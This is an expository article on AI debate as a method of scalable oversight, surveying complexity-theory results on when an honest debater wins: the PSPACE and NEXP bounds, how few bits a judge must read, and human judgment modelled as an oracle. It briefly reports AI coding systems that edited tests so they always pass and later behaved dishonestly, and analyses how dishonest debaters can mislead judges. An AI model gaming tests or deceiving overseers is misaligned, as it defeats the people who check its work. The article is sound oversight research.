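# What complexity theory proves and leaves open about AI debate as a method of oversight

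## Debate, its judge and the vocabulary of computational complexity

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a human judge decides which of them won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and drew an analogy with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them. Other researchers have since turned the analogy into exact models, in which the debaters and the judge are algorithms with stated limits, and have proved theorems about when an honest debater can win.

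### The oversight problem

Developers train AI systems partly by reward. The system produces an output, the developer scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This works well when a machine can do the scoring, for example by running tests on a program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts such automatic checks among the main drivers of recent AI progress. It also describes a case without them, in which an AI agent carries out a whole social science research project from a loosely worded brief. The agent makes many choices that the brief doesn't specify, and it might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Someone has to score the finished paper, even though it may not show that any of this happened.

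A wrong score can do harm beyond the work being scored. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in coding environments with small faults have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of these systems later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Accurate scores may also be too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but no developer can pay experts to read a full contract for each training example.

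Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI for correct work when a person cannot check that work unaided. Irving and colleagues approach it by distinguishing tasks by what the human can still do. For some tasks, such as labeling an image, a person can show the system the right behavior. For others, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize success. Few people could steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For harder tasks, a person may look at an answer, read the explanation, and still miss the flaw. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but the person may not be able to tell when an alleged flaw is bogus, so someone must also point out flaws in the criticism. In debate, two sides continue this exchange until they reach something the human can judge.

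### A debate over a pull request

A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which another programmer reviews before they are accepted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pull request to show how a debate might run. Alice is the AI that wrote the code, and Bob is the AI that reviews it.

Bob first claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function's execution on that input step by step and argues that the value is right. Bob disputes a single step of her trace, a call to a library function, saying the library does not behave as she assumes. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The human judge then looks up the version number.

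The judge has not read the pull request and may not understand most of it. Whoever was right about the version wins, and the training process rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If Alice's code is sound and she describes it truthfully, each challenge from Bob should lead to a statement that proves true when checked. If the code is broken, Bob should be able to trace the fault to a false statement. This assumes that Bob can find the fault, but Alice may be able to build an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate.

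Debate rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues write, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Complexity theory can make part of this claim exact by replacing "harder" with quantities that can be counted.

### Problems, and how hard they are

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no problems, such as "does this function return the right value on this input?" Here, a problem covers a family of inputs, and an algorithm solves it only if it answers correctly for all of them. The restriction to yes-or-no problems is less limiting than it seems, because a series of yes-or-no questions about a solution is often enough to find it.

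An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Comparing every pair in a list of n names takes roughly n² steps, or 10,000 for a list of 100. Trying every possible subset of the list takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for the same 100 names. Theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. This division is crude, since n⁵⁰ also counts as polynomial, but it is useful because a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time overall.

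P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post, illustrates the difference with Facebook friendships. Deciding whether 300 named users are all friends with one another is in P, because an algorithm can look up all 44,850 pairs. Deciding whether Facebook contains any group of 300 mutual friends is in NP, because a list of the right 300 names proves it, but nobody knows a way to find that list that is much faster than trying all the groups. Whether P and NP are the same class remains open, though *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they differ.

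PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. It consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. A program can try one line of play and then reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little memory but an enormous amount of time. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof, because whether a move wins depends on every possible reply and on the play that follows each one.

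The three classes correspond to three kinds of supervision. If a question is in P, the human could answer it directly. If it is in NP, the human can check an answer that comes with a proof. Irving and colleagues matched PSPACE to debate between opponents with unlimited computing power.

### The judge, the oracle and the guarantees

In the models, an algorithm with limited time stands in for the human judge. The papers call this algorithm the verifier, a term from older work on proofs. In the pull-request debate, the verifier looks up the version number.

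An algorithm alone is a poor substitute for a human judge, because nobody can write down the code for human judgment. The models therefore add an oracle, which takes a question, called a query, and returns yes or no in a single step. No party can inspect how it reaches the answer. A query might be "Is this paragraph of the contract fair to the tenant?" In the 2023 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle cover other outside information, such as search results and sensor readings.

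A successful debate protocol has two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater can successfully defend a correct claim, so good code gets merged whatever Bob argues. Soundness means that an honest debater can defeat a false claim, so broken code is rejected however cleverly Alice defends it. Where chance plays a part, each guarantee comes with a probability. If the judge reaches the right verdict with probability 2/3, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, though running them takes 101 times as much work. Theorists are therefore comfortable with a probability of 2/3, but much less so with one that shrinks toward 1/2 as the problem grows.

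Guarantees also differ in which inputs they cover. A worst-case guarantee covers every input, while an average-case guarantee covers most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A debate that gives the wrong verdict on 10 of 1,000 pull requests is right 99% of the time, but all 10 may be the ones that touch the login system. An average-case guarantee may be enough for training, since the reward only has to push the system toward correct answers overall, but it gives much less assurance to someone approving a particular piece of code.

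### Three costs

People who summarize results on debate tend to ask whether it is "efficient". There are at least three things to be efficient about.

The 2018 model allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so it ignores how much computation the honest debater needs. If that debater's winning strategy takes longer than any real machine could run, no training process will produce a system that plays it.

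Another resource is the dishonest debater's computation, for which a higher limit is better. Ideally, the honest strategy needs little computation and still wins against a liar who can use as much as possible. In the definition given by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest side runs in polynomial time while the opponent has no limit. The prover-estimator paper instead allows the honest Bob somewhat more computation than the Alice he faces. These definitions describe different contests, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

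Then there is the human judgment that a debate consumes. Both the debaters and the judge may query the oracle, but the queries mean different things in practice, as the 2023 paper explains. When a debater queries it, a model is predicting what a person would say. When the judge queries it, an actual person has to answer. Only the judge's queries go on the human bill. (Some papers also use "query" for each bit of the debate's transcript that the judge reads, which is a related cost but a different unit.)

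A theorem can give a strong result about one of these resources and leave another unaddressed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount a judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so its result doesn't establish whether a real model could play the winning side.

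Li and colleagues give a sharper example in a footnote. Alice splits her claim into 99 subclaims, splits each of those into 99 more, and continues for five levels, until a person could judge each piece directly. The bottom level has 99⁵ pieces, about 9.5 billion. A known protocol needs a human to judge only one of them. That summary is true but badly misleading, because the protocol's running time still grows with the full 9.5 billion, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases.

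### What a proof can settle

An open question about debate is well-posed if it specifies which protocols are allowed, what resources each party has, how the oracle behaves, and what counts as winning. A proof or a counterexample would settle such a question, but no theorem would settle a question that leaves any of these unspecified.

The question "can this class of problems be decided with fewer queries?" is too vague to be settled by a protocol or a proof. In a precise version, the protocols are all those in which Alice splits claims into subclaims by an agreed rule, and Bob and the judge may question her however they like. The judge gets at most m queries. The oracle gives each question one fixed answer, and nobody can learn anything about it except by asking. The judge must reach the right verdict on every input with probability at least 2/3. The question can then be settled by exhibiting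 a protocol that needs at most m queries or by proving that none exists.

A well-posed question can still be hard, as P versus NP has been open for 55 years. But such questions can now be settled quickly, and experts can be wrong about the answers. Many theorists relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity reported. A month later, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks this as the field's most important result of the year so far.

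A modeling assumption, by contrast, is a claim that some part of the mathematics matches real judges, debaters or training, and no proof inside the model can establish it. Open mathematical questions and modeling assumptions often appear together. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists two such problems: whether anyone can improve a particular bound in prover-estimator debate or show that it is tight, and how to determine when different pieces of evidence are independent in practice. Mathematicians can work on the first without empirical data, but the second requires examining the evidence itself, and UK AISI expects the answer to vary with the subject.

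The most important assumption for debate is about whether the oracle's human answers behave like a fixed function. Li and colleagues model them that way, so the same question always gets the same answer, and that answer is correct by definition. Real reviewers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use a looser model, in which each answer is an independent random draw even when the question repeats. They also point out that the framing of true evidence can change how people interpret it. A fixed function can account for framing by treating each wording as a separate question, but then a debater who chooses the wording can influence the answer.

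The assumption that judges err independently may be no more realistic. If 101 reviewers are each right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if they all learned the same wrong thing about the library, asking 101 of them is no better than asking one. UK AISI takes the second case seriously and describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges. A theorist can work out what follows from either model, or look for a protocol that works under both, but finding out which model a given group of reviewers resembles requires studying those reviewers.

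## Debaters with unlimited computing power: PSPACE and how little the judge must read

The first theorem about AI debate assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate of polynomially many steps, played optimally, ends with the right answer. Optimal play means a debater who has a winning move always finds it, however long the search takes.

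Debates of this kind can't decide questions outside PSPACE. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains why in a footnote. A program can work out who wins by playing out every possible debate, one after another, with only about enough memory for one transcript. So debates of polynomial length and programs with polynomial memory decide exactly the same questions.

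### A game on a formula

Suppose Alice makes a single statement x about a question q, and the judge runs a quick check H(q, x). The answer to q is "yes" if some x passes, which is the definition of NP. Now let Bob reply with a statement y. The answer is "yes" if there is an x such that, for every y, the check H(q, x, y) passes. Each further statement by Alice adds a "there exists" to this condition, and each further reply by Bob adds a "for all". With a fixed number of statements, debate reaches one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with P and NP. For debate to reach PSPACE, the number of statements has to grow with the length of the question.

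In a small example of the game, Alice defends the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which "x or y" is true and y differs from z. Each variable is either true or false. Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and then Alice picks z. If Alice sets x to true and z to the opposite of y, she wins whatever Bob picks, so the claim is true. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could set y equal to z and win. In both versions, the judge only has to plug three values into the condition.

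The honest side wins every such game. If a true formula begins with "there exists", some choice leaves a true formula, and Alice makes that choice. If it begins with "for all", every choice Bob could make leaves a true formula. The formula is therefore still true when no variables remain and the judge evaluates it. If the formula is false at the start, Bob can keep it false in the same way. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to play, and the judge sees one of them.

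### Halving a computation

This proves the result for formulas. To extend it to the rest of PSPACE, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of this kind. The idea behind the rewriting is easier to follow as a debate about a computation.

A snapshot is the full contents of a program's memory at one moment, together with its place in the code. A program has run for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and Alice claims that it ended by printing "yes". In the first round, she states the snapshot at the midpoint, step 524,288, and Bob picks the half of the run that he disputes. They then do the same with that half, and so on. The disputed stretch is 262,144 steps long after two rounds, 1,024 after ten, and a single step after 20. The judge then applies the program's rule once to the snapshot before that step and checks whether the result matches the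 snapshot after it.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can always choose a stretch that starts with a correct snapshot and ends with a wrong one. The whole run is such a stretch, because everyone knows how the program started and Alice is wrong about how it ended. Each time she states a midpoint, Bob compares it with the real one. If hers is wrong, he picks the first half, and if it's right, he picks the second. After 20 rounds Alice is committed to a single step from a correct snapshot to a wrong one, and the judge can see that it breaks the rule. If her claim is true and she reports every midpoint correctly, the final step follows the rule whichever halves Bob picks.

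This exchange expresses the formula, since Alice asserts that there exists a midpoint such that, for both halves, the run is as she describes.

The same method covers all of PSPACE, because a program with limited memory has a limited number of possible snapshots. If a snapshot fits in 300 bits, there are at most 2³⁰⁰ of them, and a program that returned to an earlier one would loop forever. So any run that finishes takes at most 2³⁰⁰ steps, about 10⁹⁰, and 300 rounds of halving reduce it to one step. Alice's 300 midpoints total 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

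Irving and colleagues also apply halving to counting. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. Bob asks her to count the primes below 2¹⁹ and the remaining primes separately. She can choose where to put the error, but her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong figure and asks her to split that range in half again. After 20 splits, she is making a false claim about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test.

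Halving works only for deterministic computations, a restriction the 2018 paper mentions in a footnote. If the program tosses coins as it runs, two honest runs have different snapshots at step 524,288, so Bob has no definite snapshot to compare with Alice's midpoint.

### An older theorem and its assumptions

Most of this mathematics dates from 1981, when Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied computations that alternate between "there exists" and "for all". They proved that polynomial time with alternation has the same power as polynomial memory. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes their result as a contest. Two players with unlimited computing power argue for polynomially many rounds about whether an input has some property, and a polynomial-time referee reads the whole exchange and names the winner. The 2018 debate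 model of Irving and colleagues has the same structure, with trained models as the players and a person as the referee. They proposed that training the models against themselves would push them toward optimal play.

Feigenbaum also lists changes to the game that leave its power at PSPACE. One player can even choose its moves by tossing coins, so the other is in effect proving claims to a random questioner. This equivalence fails once the judge depends on a black box such as human judgment, so it doesn't show that debate can do without Bob.

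The theorem lets one choose a different judge for each problem and assumes that this judge never makes a mistake. A developer who trains models has the same people for every problem and can change little except their instructions. An occasional error may also do more harm than its frequency suggests, because a dishonest Alice decides where in the computation to put her false step. If the judge misreads one rare kind of step, she may be able to make the debate end there. Irving and colleagues expect that above some threshold of judging skill, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

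The debaters' unlimited power matters just as much. In the halving game, Bob has to know the true midpoint, and the obvious way to learn it is to run the program. Any laptop can run a million steps, but no physical computer could run 10⁹⁰.

The PSPACE result also depends on optimal play. When two strong players finish a game of Go, a novice can count the score, but the score of one game doesn't prove that the winner could have beaten every other line of play. It is evidence of that only if the loser played as well as possible. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 blog post, argues that debate reaches a smaller class if we don't assume optimal play and count only problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify. The judge in a PSPACE debate relies on Bob having looked for the best objection, but can't confirm from the transcript that he did.

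Irving and colleagues wrote that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They used the analogy to argue only that a weak judge need not, in principle, be what limits a system trained by debate.

### Questioning copies of a debater

In the debates so far, both sides see everything that anyone writes. Hiding some of it makes debate more powerful. Li and colleagues credit Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with a 1997 model in which competing provers communicate privately with the judge. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains that such games with polynomially many turns decide exactly the problems in EXP, those solvable in exponential time. The program that plays out every debate in turn no longer works for these games, because it evaluates one position at a time, while a player who can't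 see the whole position has to make the same move in all the positions that look the same to that player.

Barnes and colleagues arrived at a related idea from experiments in which human debaters argued about short, tricky physics questions and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. One debate concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The argument needed "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice and air together in another. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one adopted the meaning that saved it. With about 250 characters per turn, the honest debater often couldn't make the switch clear to the judge.

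Their remedy is cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved when she made a statement, before she knew how he would attack it. For example, he asks whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says yes, he attacks the step where it can't include the air, and if the copy says no, he attacks the other step. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. This is easy to arrange with software because a developer can save a model and run it again. For people, Barnes and colleagues had to devise substitutes, such as teams of two with one partner kept out of the room.

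They state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is a scaled-up version of NP, in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Ordinary debate has trouble with such proofs because Alice can't write them down. Halving fails too if each snapshot has exponentially many bits, because Alice can describe each midpoint only vaguely, and each description may fit an enormous number of snapshots. Barnes and colleagues show that after two rounds, Bob can no longer isolate the false half with a feasible number of questions.

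Coloring a network shows how copies help. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a short program tells which points are linked. Alice claims that three colors are enough to color every point so that no two linked points match. The coloring is far too long to write down, so Bob asks copies of Alice for the color of one point each. Each copy hears only its own question, so its answer can depend on nothing else, and the answers to all possible questions make up one complete coloring. If no valid coloring exists, two linked points in this one must have the same color. Bob can find them with his unlimited computing power, and he asks one copy about each. The judge confirms that the points are linked and that their colors match. If the copies answer at random, Bob asks several of them about the same point until two disagree.

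*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) had already characterized NEXP by games whose players have imperfect information or imperfect recall. Cross-examination gives Alice imperfect recall, since no copy of her remembers what the others were asked.

The extra power depends on Bob being able to predict how copies of Alice would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other and know the same things. They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A lying Alice wants her copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to Bob, who thinks exactly as they do. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same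 move. If they are right, training would have no stable strategy to settle on. They report an impression that cross-examination helped in their physics debates, but give no measured success rate.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

A judge who runs in polynomial time may have to read the whole debate, and even for the very small memory in the halving example, Alice writes 11 kilobytes of midpoints. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how much of the debate the judge needs to read. Take a function f that turns an n-bit input into a 0 or a 1. Alice argues that the answer is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well. This number includes bits of both the input and the debate, and the judge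 can choose what to read next based on what it has read so far. The definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computation.

The basic protocol uses a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes f. Alice writes down the value of every gate, ending with the output. If her output is wrong, Bob points to the first gate, in order of computation, whose value is wrong. Both of that gate's inputs are right, but its output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log(s) bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and then the three values at that gate, so DQC(f) is at most log(s) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, this bound is 23 bits.

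Bob's pointer does the same job as his choices in the halving game. There he chose "first half" or "second half" 20 times, and those choices, written as zeros and ones, are the binary address of a single step. Here Alice writes out the whole computation at once, and Bob can give the address in one go. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocol cross-examination too, but it involves no copies of a debater.)

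They give another bound for circuits of small depth, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Alice and Bob take turns walking back from the output toward the inputs, each picking the wire that supports their side. The judge reads the path and one input bit, for a total of at most d + 1 bits when the circuit has depth d. For circuits with two inputs per gate, this bound is at most two bits lower than the bound by size, because a circuit of depth d needs fewer than 2ᵈ gates.

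Their main theorem applies the gate-checking protocol to the judge. Every problem in PSPACE can be solved by a debate with a polynomial-time judge. For inputs of length n, a circuit with m gates can do this judge's work, where m is at most a fixed power of n. After the debate, Alice writes out every gate of the judge's calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate, reading log(m) + 3 bits. This is O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n.

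The theorem also has a converse, so the functions with a DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives advice, a string of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length n. It is like a single handbook for all questions of exactly 10,000 characters. The advice doesn't have to be computable. It is needed because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each input length and doesn't require one program to produce all of these judges.

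The proof of the converse starts with a judge that reads ℓ bits. The first position it reads is fixed, the second can be either of two, the third any of four, and so on, so it reads at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions over all possible debates. If ℓ is a constant multiple of log n, this number is polynomial in n. We can delete every round that the judge doesn't read in any of these debates. When the honest debater reaches a deleted round, she imagines a reply her opponent might have made and continues from there. Her strategy still wins because it works against every possible reply. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and the judge's reading plan fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

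Counting positions also gives a lower bound. Suppose f depends on all n of its input bits, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping it changes the answer. If the judge would not read a certain input bit in any possible debate, flipping that bit cannot change the verdict, even when it changes the right answer. So the 2ˡ − 1 positions must include all n input bits, and the judge must read more than log n bits. For an input of a million bits, roughly a 20,000-word document, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

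In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge makes O(log n) queries, with a constant that depends on the problem. For a million-bit input, the minimum is around 20 queries, but if the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits. That is still remarkably little, but the theorem gives no single upper bound for all problems in PSPACE. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this size, whatever the complexity of the problem.

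Bits are also an odd unit for measuring human effort. The protocol works because everyone knows the judge's circuit, so Alice can write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate and Bob can dispute one gate. We have no such circuit for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include human judgment as an oracle and judges whose workings the debaters can't see.

### Judges who toss coins

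Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, had proved something that looks stronger. A judge with O(log n) coin tosses can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the input is. The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, so a false move leaves traces in many places and a few random samples are likely to hit one. On "no" instances the judge may err with a small fixed probability. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later made such debates much shorter. If a circuit of size s defines the ordinary debate, the encoded version has length s up to logarithmic factors.

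The constant is consistent with the minimum of log n because the two results count different things. Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those it reads from the input. That suits a short question with a long argument about it, but it suits the pull request from the opening section much less, because the input there is the code, and the reviewer has too much of it to read.

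Coin tosses help the judge very little when the input bits it reads are counted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomized judge who is right with probability at least 2/3 must still read at least log n − 3 bits if the function depends on its whole input. For each input bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers. Alice plays the honest strategy for the input whose answer is 0, and Bob plays the honest strategy for the one whose answer is 1. Both inputs then produce the same transcript, so the judge can distinguish them only by reading the bit where they differ. Once the coin tosses are fixed, a judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can only ever look at fewer than n/8 input positions. For at least 7/8 of the pairs, it never reads the differing bit, so it gets one of the two inputs wrong. Its error rate over all the paired inputs is therefore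 at least 7/16, more than the permitted 1/3.

### A small improvement that would advance circuit complexity

For a million-bit input, then, a judge must read at least 20 bits whenever the function depends on all of its input. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proving that some problem in P requires a few more, say 26, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, the study of how many gates it takes to compute a function.

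The argument applies the circuit bound in reverse. If a circuit with s gates computes a function, then the function has a debate in which the judge reads at most log(s) + 3 bits. If the judge must read at least log(n) + 6 bits in every debate for that function, then log(s) + 3 must be at least log(n) + 6, so s must be at least 8n. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem was about 5n gates, according to the February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which cites a 2002 paper by Kazuo Iwama and Hiroki Morizumi.

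A bound of 5n is tiny, since a problem in P may have circuits with n² or n⁵⁰ gates. Most functions need exponentially many gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but it is hard to name a specific one and prove that it has no small circuit. A proof that some problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates would show that P and NP are different.

Some problem in P may have a debate query complexity of at least log(n) + 6. Proving this bound for a single function would settle the question, as would finding protocols that handle every problem in P with fewer queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the obvious approach to finding such protocols, applying the gate-checking trick again to the new judge, doesn't keep lowering the number of queries. When the judge's circuit is already about as large as its reading plan, another application only makes the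 judge read three more bits.

Proving stronger lower bounds for circuits wouldn't necessarily answer the question either, since the implication runs in only one direction. A function might need an enormous circuit and still have a debate in which the judge reads very little, and many theorists expect this of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Proving a lower bound for debates therefore requires more than proving a lower bound for circuits of the corresponding size.

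This limits what the AI-found results of late 2026 can contribute. OpenAI's November proof about the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, concerns linear circuits, whose gates only add numbers and multiply them by constants. The proof that VP and VNP differ concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. The circuits in the debate bound work on single bits with arbitrary two-input gates, and lower bounds for linear or algebraic circuits don't automatically carry over to them. Decades of slow progress on bit circuits suggest that the debate question is hard, though researchers didn't have such AI systems during that time.

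## Human judgment as a black box, and whether a second debater is needed

The gate-checking protocol needs a circuit for the judge. Nobody has one for a human, so the models of debate use an oracle instead. In the simplest version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out in 2023, the oracle is a fixed function.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example of a computation that uses such an oracle. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI a plan to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, so the plan calls the oracle for each study.

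An AI carrying out the plan predicts the expert's verdict on each study, using what it learned in pretraining and in debates against itself. A real expert answers only during training, and only when the judge asks. After training, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' setup, the debate runs without human answers, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

In this model, the debaters query the same human-judgment oracle as the judge, so their predictions are always right. A real debater that mispredicts experts on 5 percent of studies doesn't have this oracle. The model also leaves out anything an AI knows that no person could confirm. Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle to represent such knowledge.

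### Theorems that survive an oracle

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes. Suppose the program in the halving game asks an expert (the oracle) a question at some of its steps. The halving still ends at a single step, and if that step is a question to the expert, the judge can check it by asking the expert the same question. The argument works for any kind of program step, as long as the judge can check a single one.

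IP = PSPACE, the best-known theorem about proofs with a single prover, doesn't relativize. In an interactive proof, Alice has no opponent. The judge tosses coins to decide what to ask her and then accepts or rejects her claim. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs cover all of PSPACE. If the theorem also held for human judgment, a debate over a PSPACE problem wouldn't need Bob.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas give the right values when x and y are 0 or 1, but they are also defined for other numbers, such as 17.

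Suppose Alice claims that "x or y" is true for all four settings of x and y, when it is true for only three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, she is claiming that the four values of x + y − xy add up to 4. The judge asks her for a formula in x alone that gives the sum over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so she has to offer a false one whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around after 100. The judge now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 17. Alice's formula gives 35, and the true one gives 18. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance that the two values would agree was at most 1 in 101.

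Alice now has to defend her claim that 17 + y − 17y sums to 35 over y = 0 and y = 1, and she offers the line 17 + y. The judge picks another random number, say 5, and can now evaluate x + y − xy at x = 17 and y = 5 without her help. The result is −63, which is 38 modulo 101 and doesn't match the 22 that Alice's line gives. With 300 variables, the judge would need 300 such rounds to check a count over 2³⁰⁰ settings. Shamir's proof for PSPACE adds steps that keep the polynomials from growing too large.

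The judge can't complete its last calculation when the formula includes questions to an oracle, which here is the human expert. If one of those questions depends on x and y, the judge may need the expert's answer for x = 17 and y = 5. But the expert can only answer questions written in zeros and ones, because other values don't describe any actual study.

No other proof can get around this, because the theorem itself is false with some oracles. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) reviews the earlier results. In 1994, Richard Chang and colleagues showed that with a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses, interactive proofs can't decide every problem in PSPACE (with probability 1 over the tosses). The PCP theorem also fails with some oracles. It says that any proof a polynomial-time judge can check can be re-encoded so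 that reading three random bits gives the judge real evidence about whether the claim is true. Lance Fortnow constructed an oracle with which, for any fixed power of the input's length, some problem in NP requires the judge to read more bits than that.

### Flipping one answer

Barbara and colleagues proved a limit closer to everyday oversight, since it concerns computations that are feasible to run. For any time limit t, they found a computation of about t steps for which a single prover can't convince a judge that makes far fewer than t queries to a random oracle. The judge could run the computation itself with about t queries, so the prover's help reduces its queries by at most a constant factor. Exchanging many messages doesn't help. Cryptography doesn't either, because the limit still holds when the judge only has to resist cheaters with bounded computing power.

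The idea behind the proof works for any verdict that depends on every answer. Suppose a program asks an expert 1,000 questions and accepts if the number of yes answers is even. For one expert that number is 612, so an honest Alice can convince the judge. A second expert gives the same answers except on question 417, which makes the count odd, so the program should reject. But a dishonest Alice can still follow the honest strategy for the first expert, using the first expert's answer to question 417 whenever she needs it. She tells the judge the same things in both cases, so the judge can tell which expert is involved only by asking the expert question 417.

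A judge who asks 100 of the questions will miss a randomly chosen one at least 90 percent of the time. The judge has to ask at least a third of the questions to be right with probability 2/3 no matter which one the experts disagree on. Lying takes Alice no more computation than telling the truth, so limiting her computing power doesn't help the judge.

This argument fails when Bob takes part, because he can consult the real expert. Alice lists her 1,000 answers, Bob says number 417 is wrong, and the judge asks question 417. If Bob challenges a correct answer, he loses. Either way, the judge needs one query.

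### Must a useful theorem relativize?

UK AISI's alignment team argues from this contrast that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team observes that in many tasks that need oversight, some steps count as correct only because people would judge them so. People can answer questions, but nobody can write their judgment as a circuit or extend it to questions in which a bit is replaced by a number such as 17. A protocol that needs either the circuit or the extension can't use a human judge. The team concludes that a useful theorem must hold when judgment is a black box, which it takes to mean any black box, or at least a typical one.

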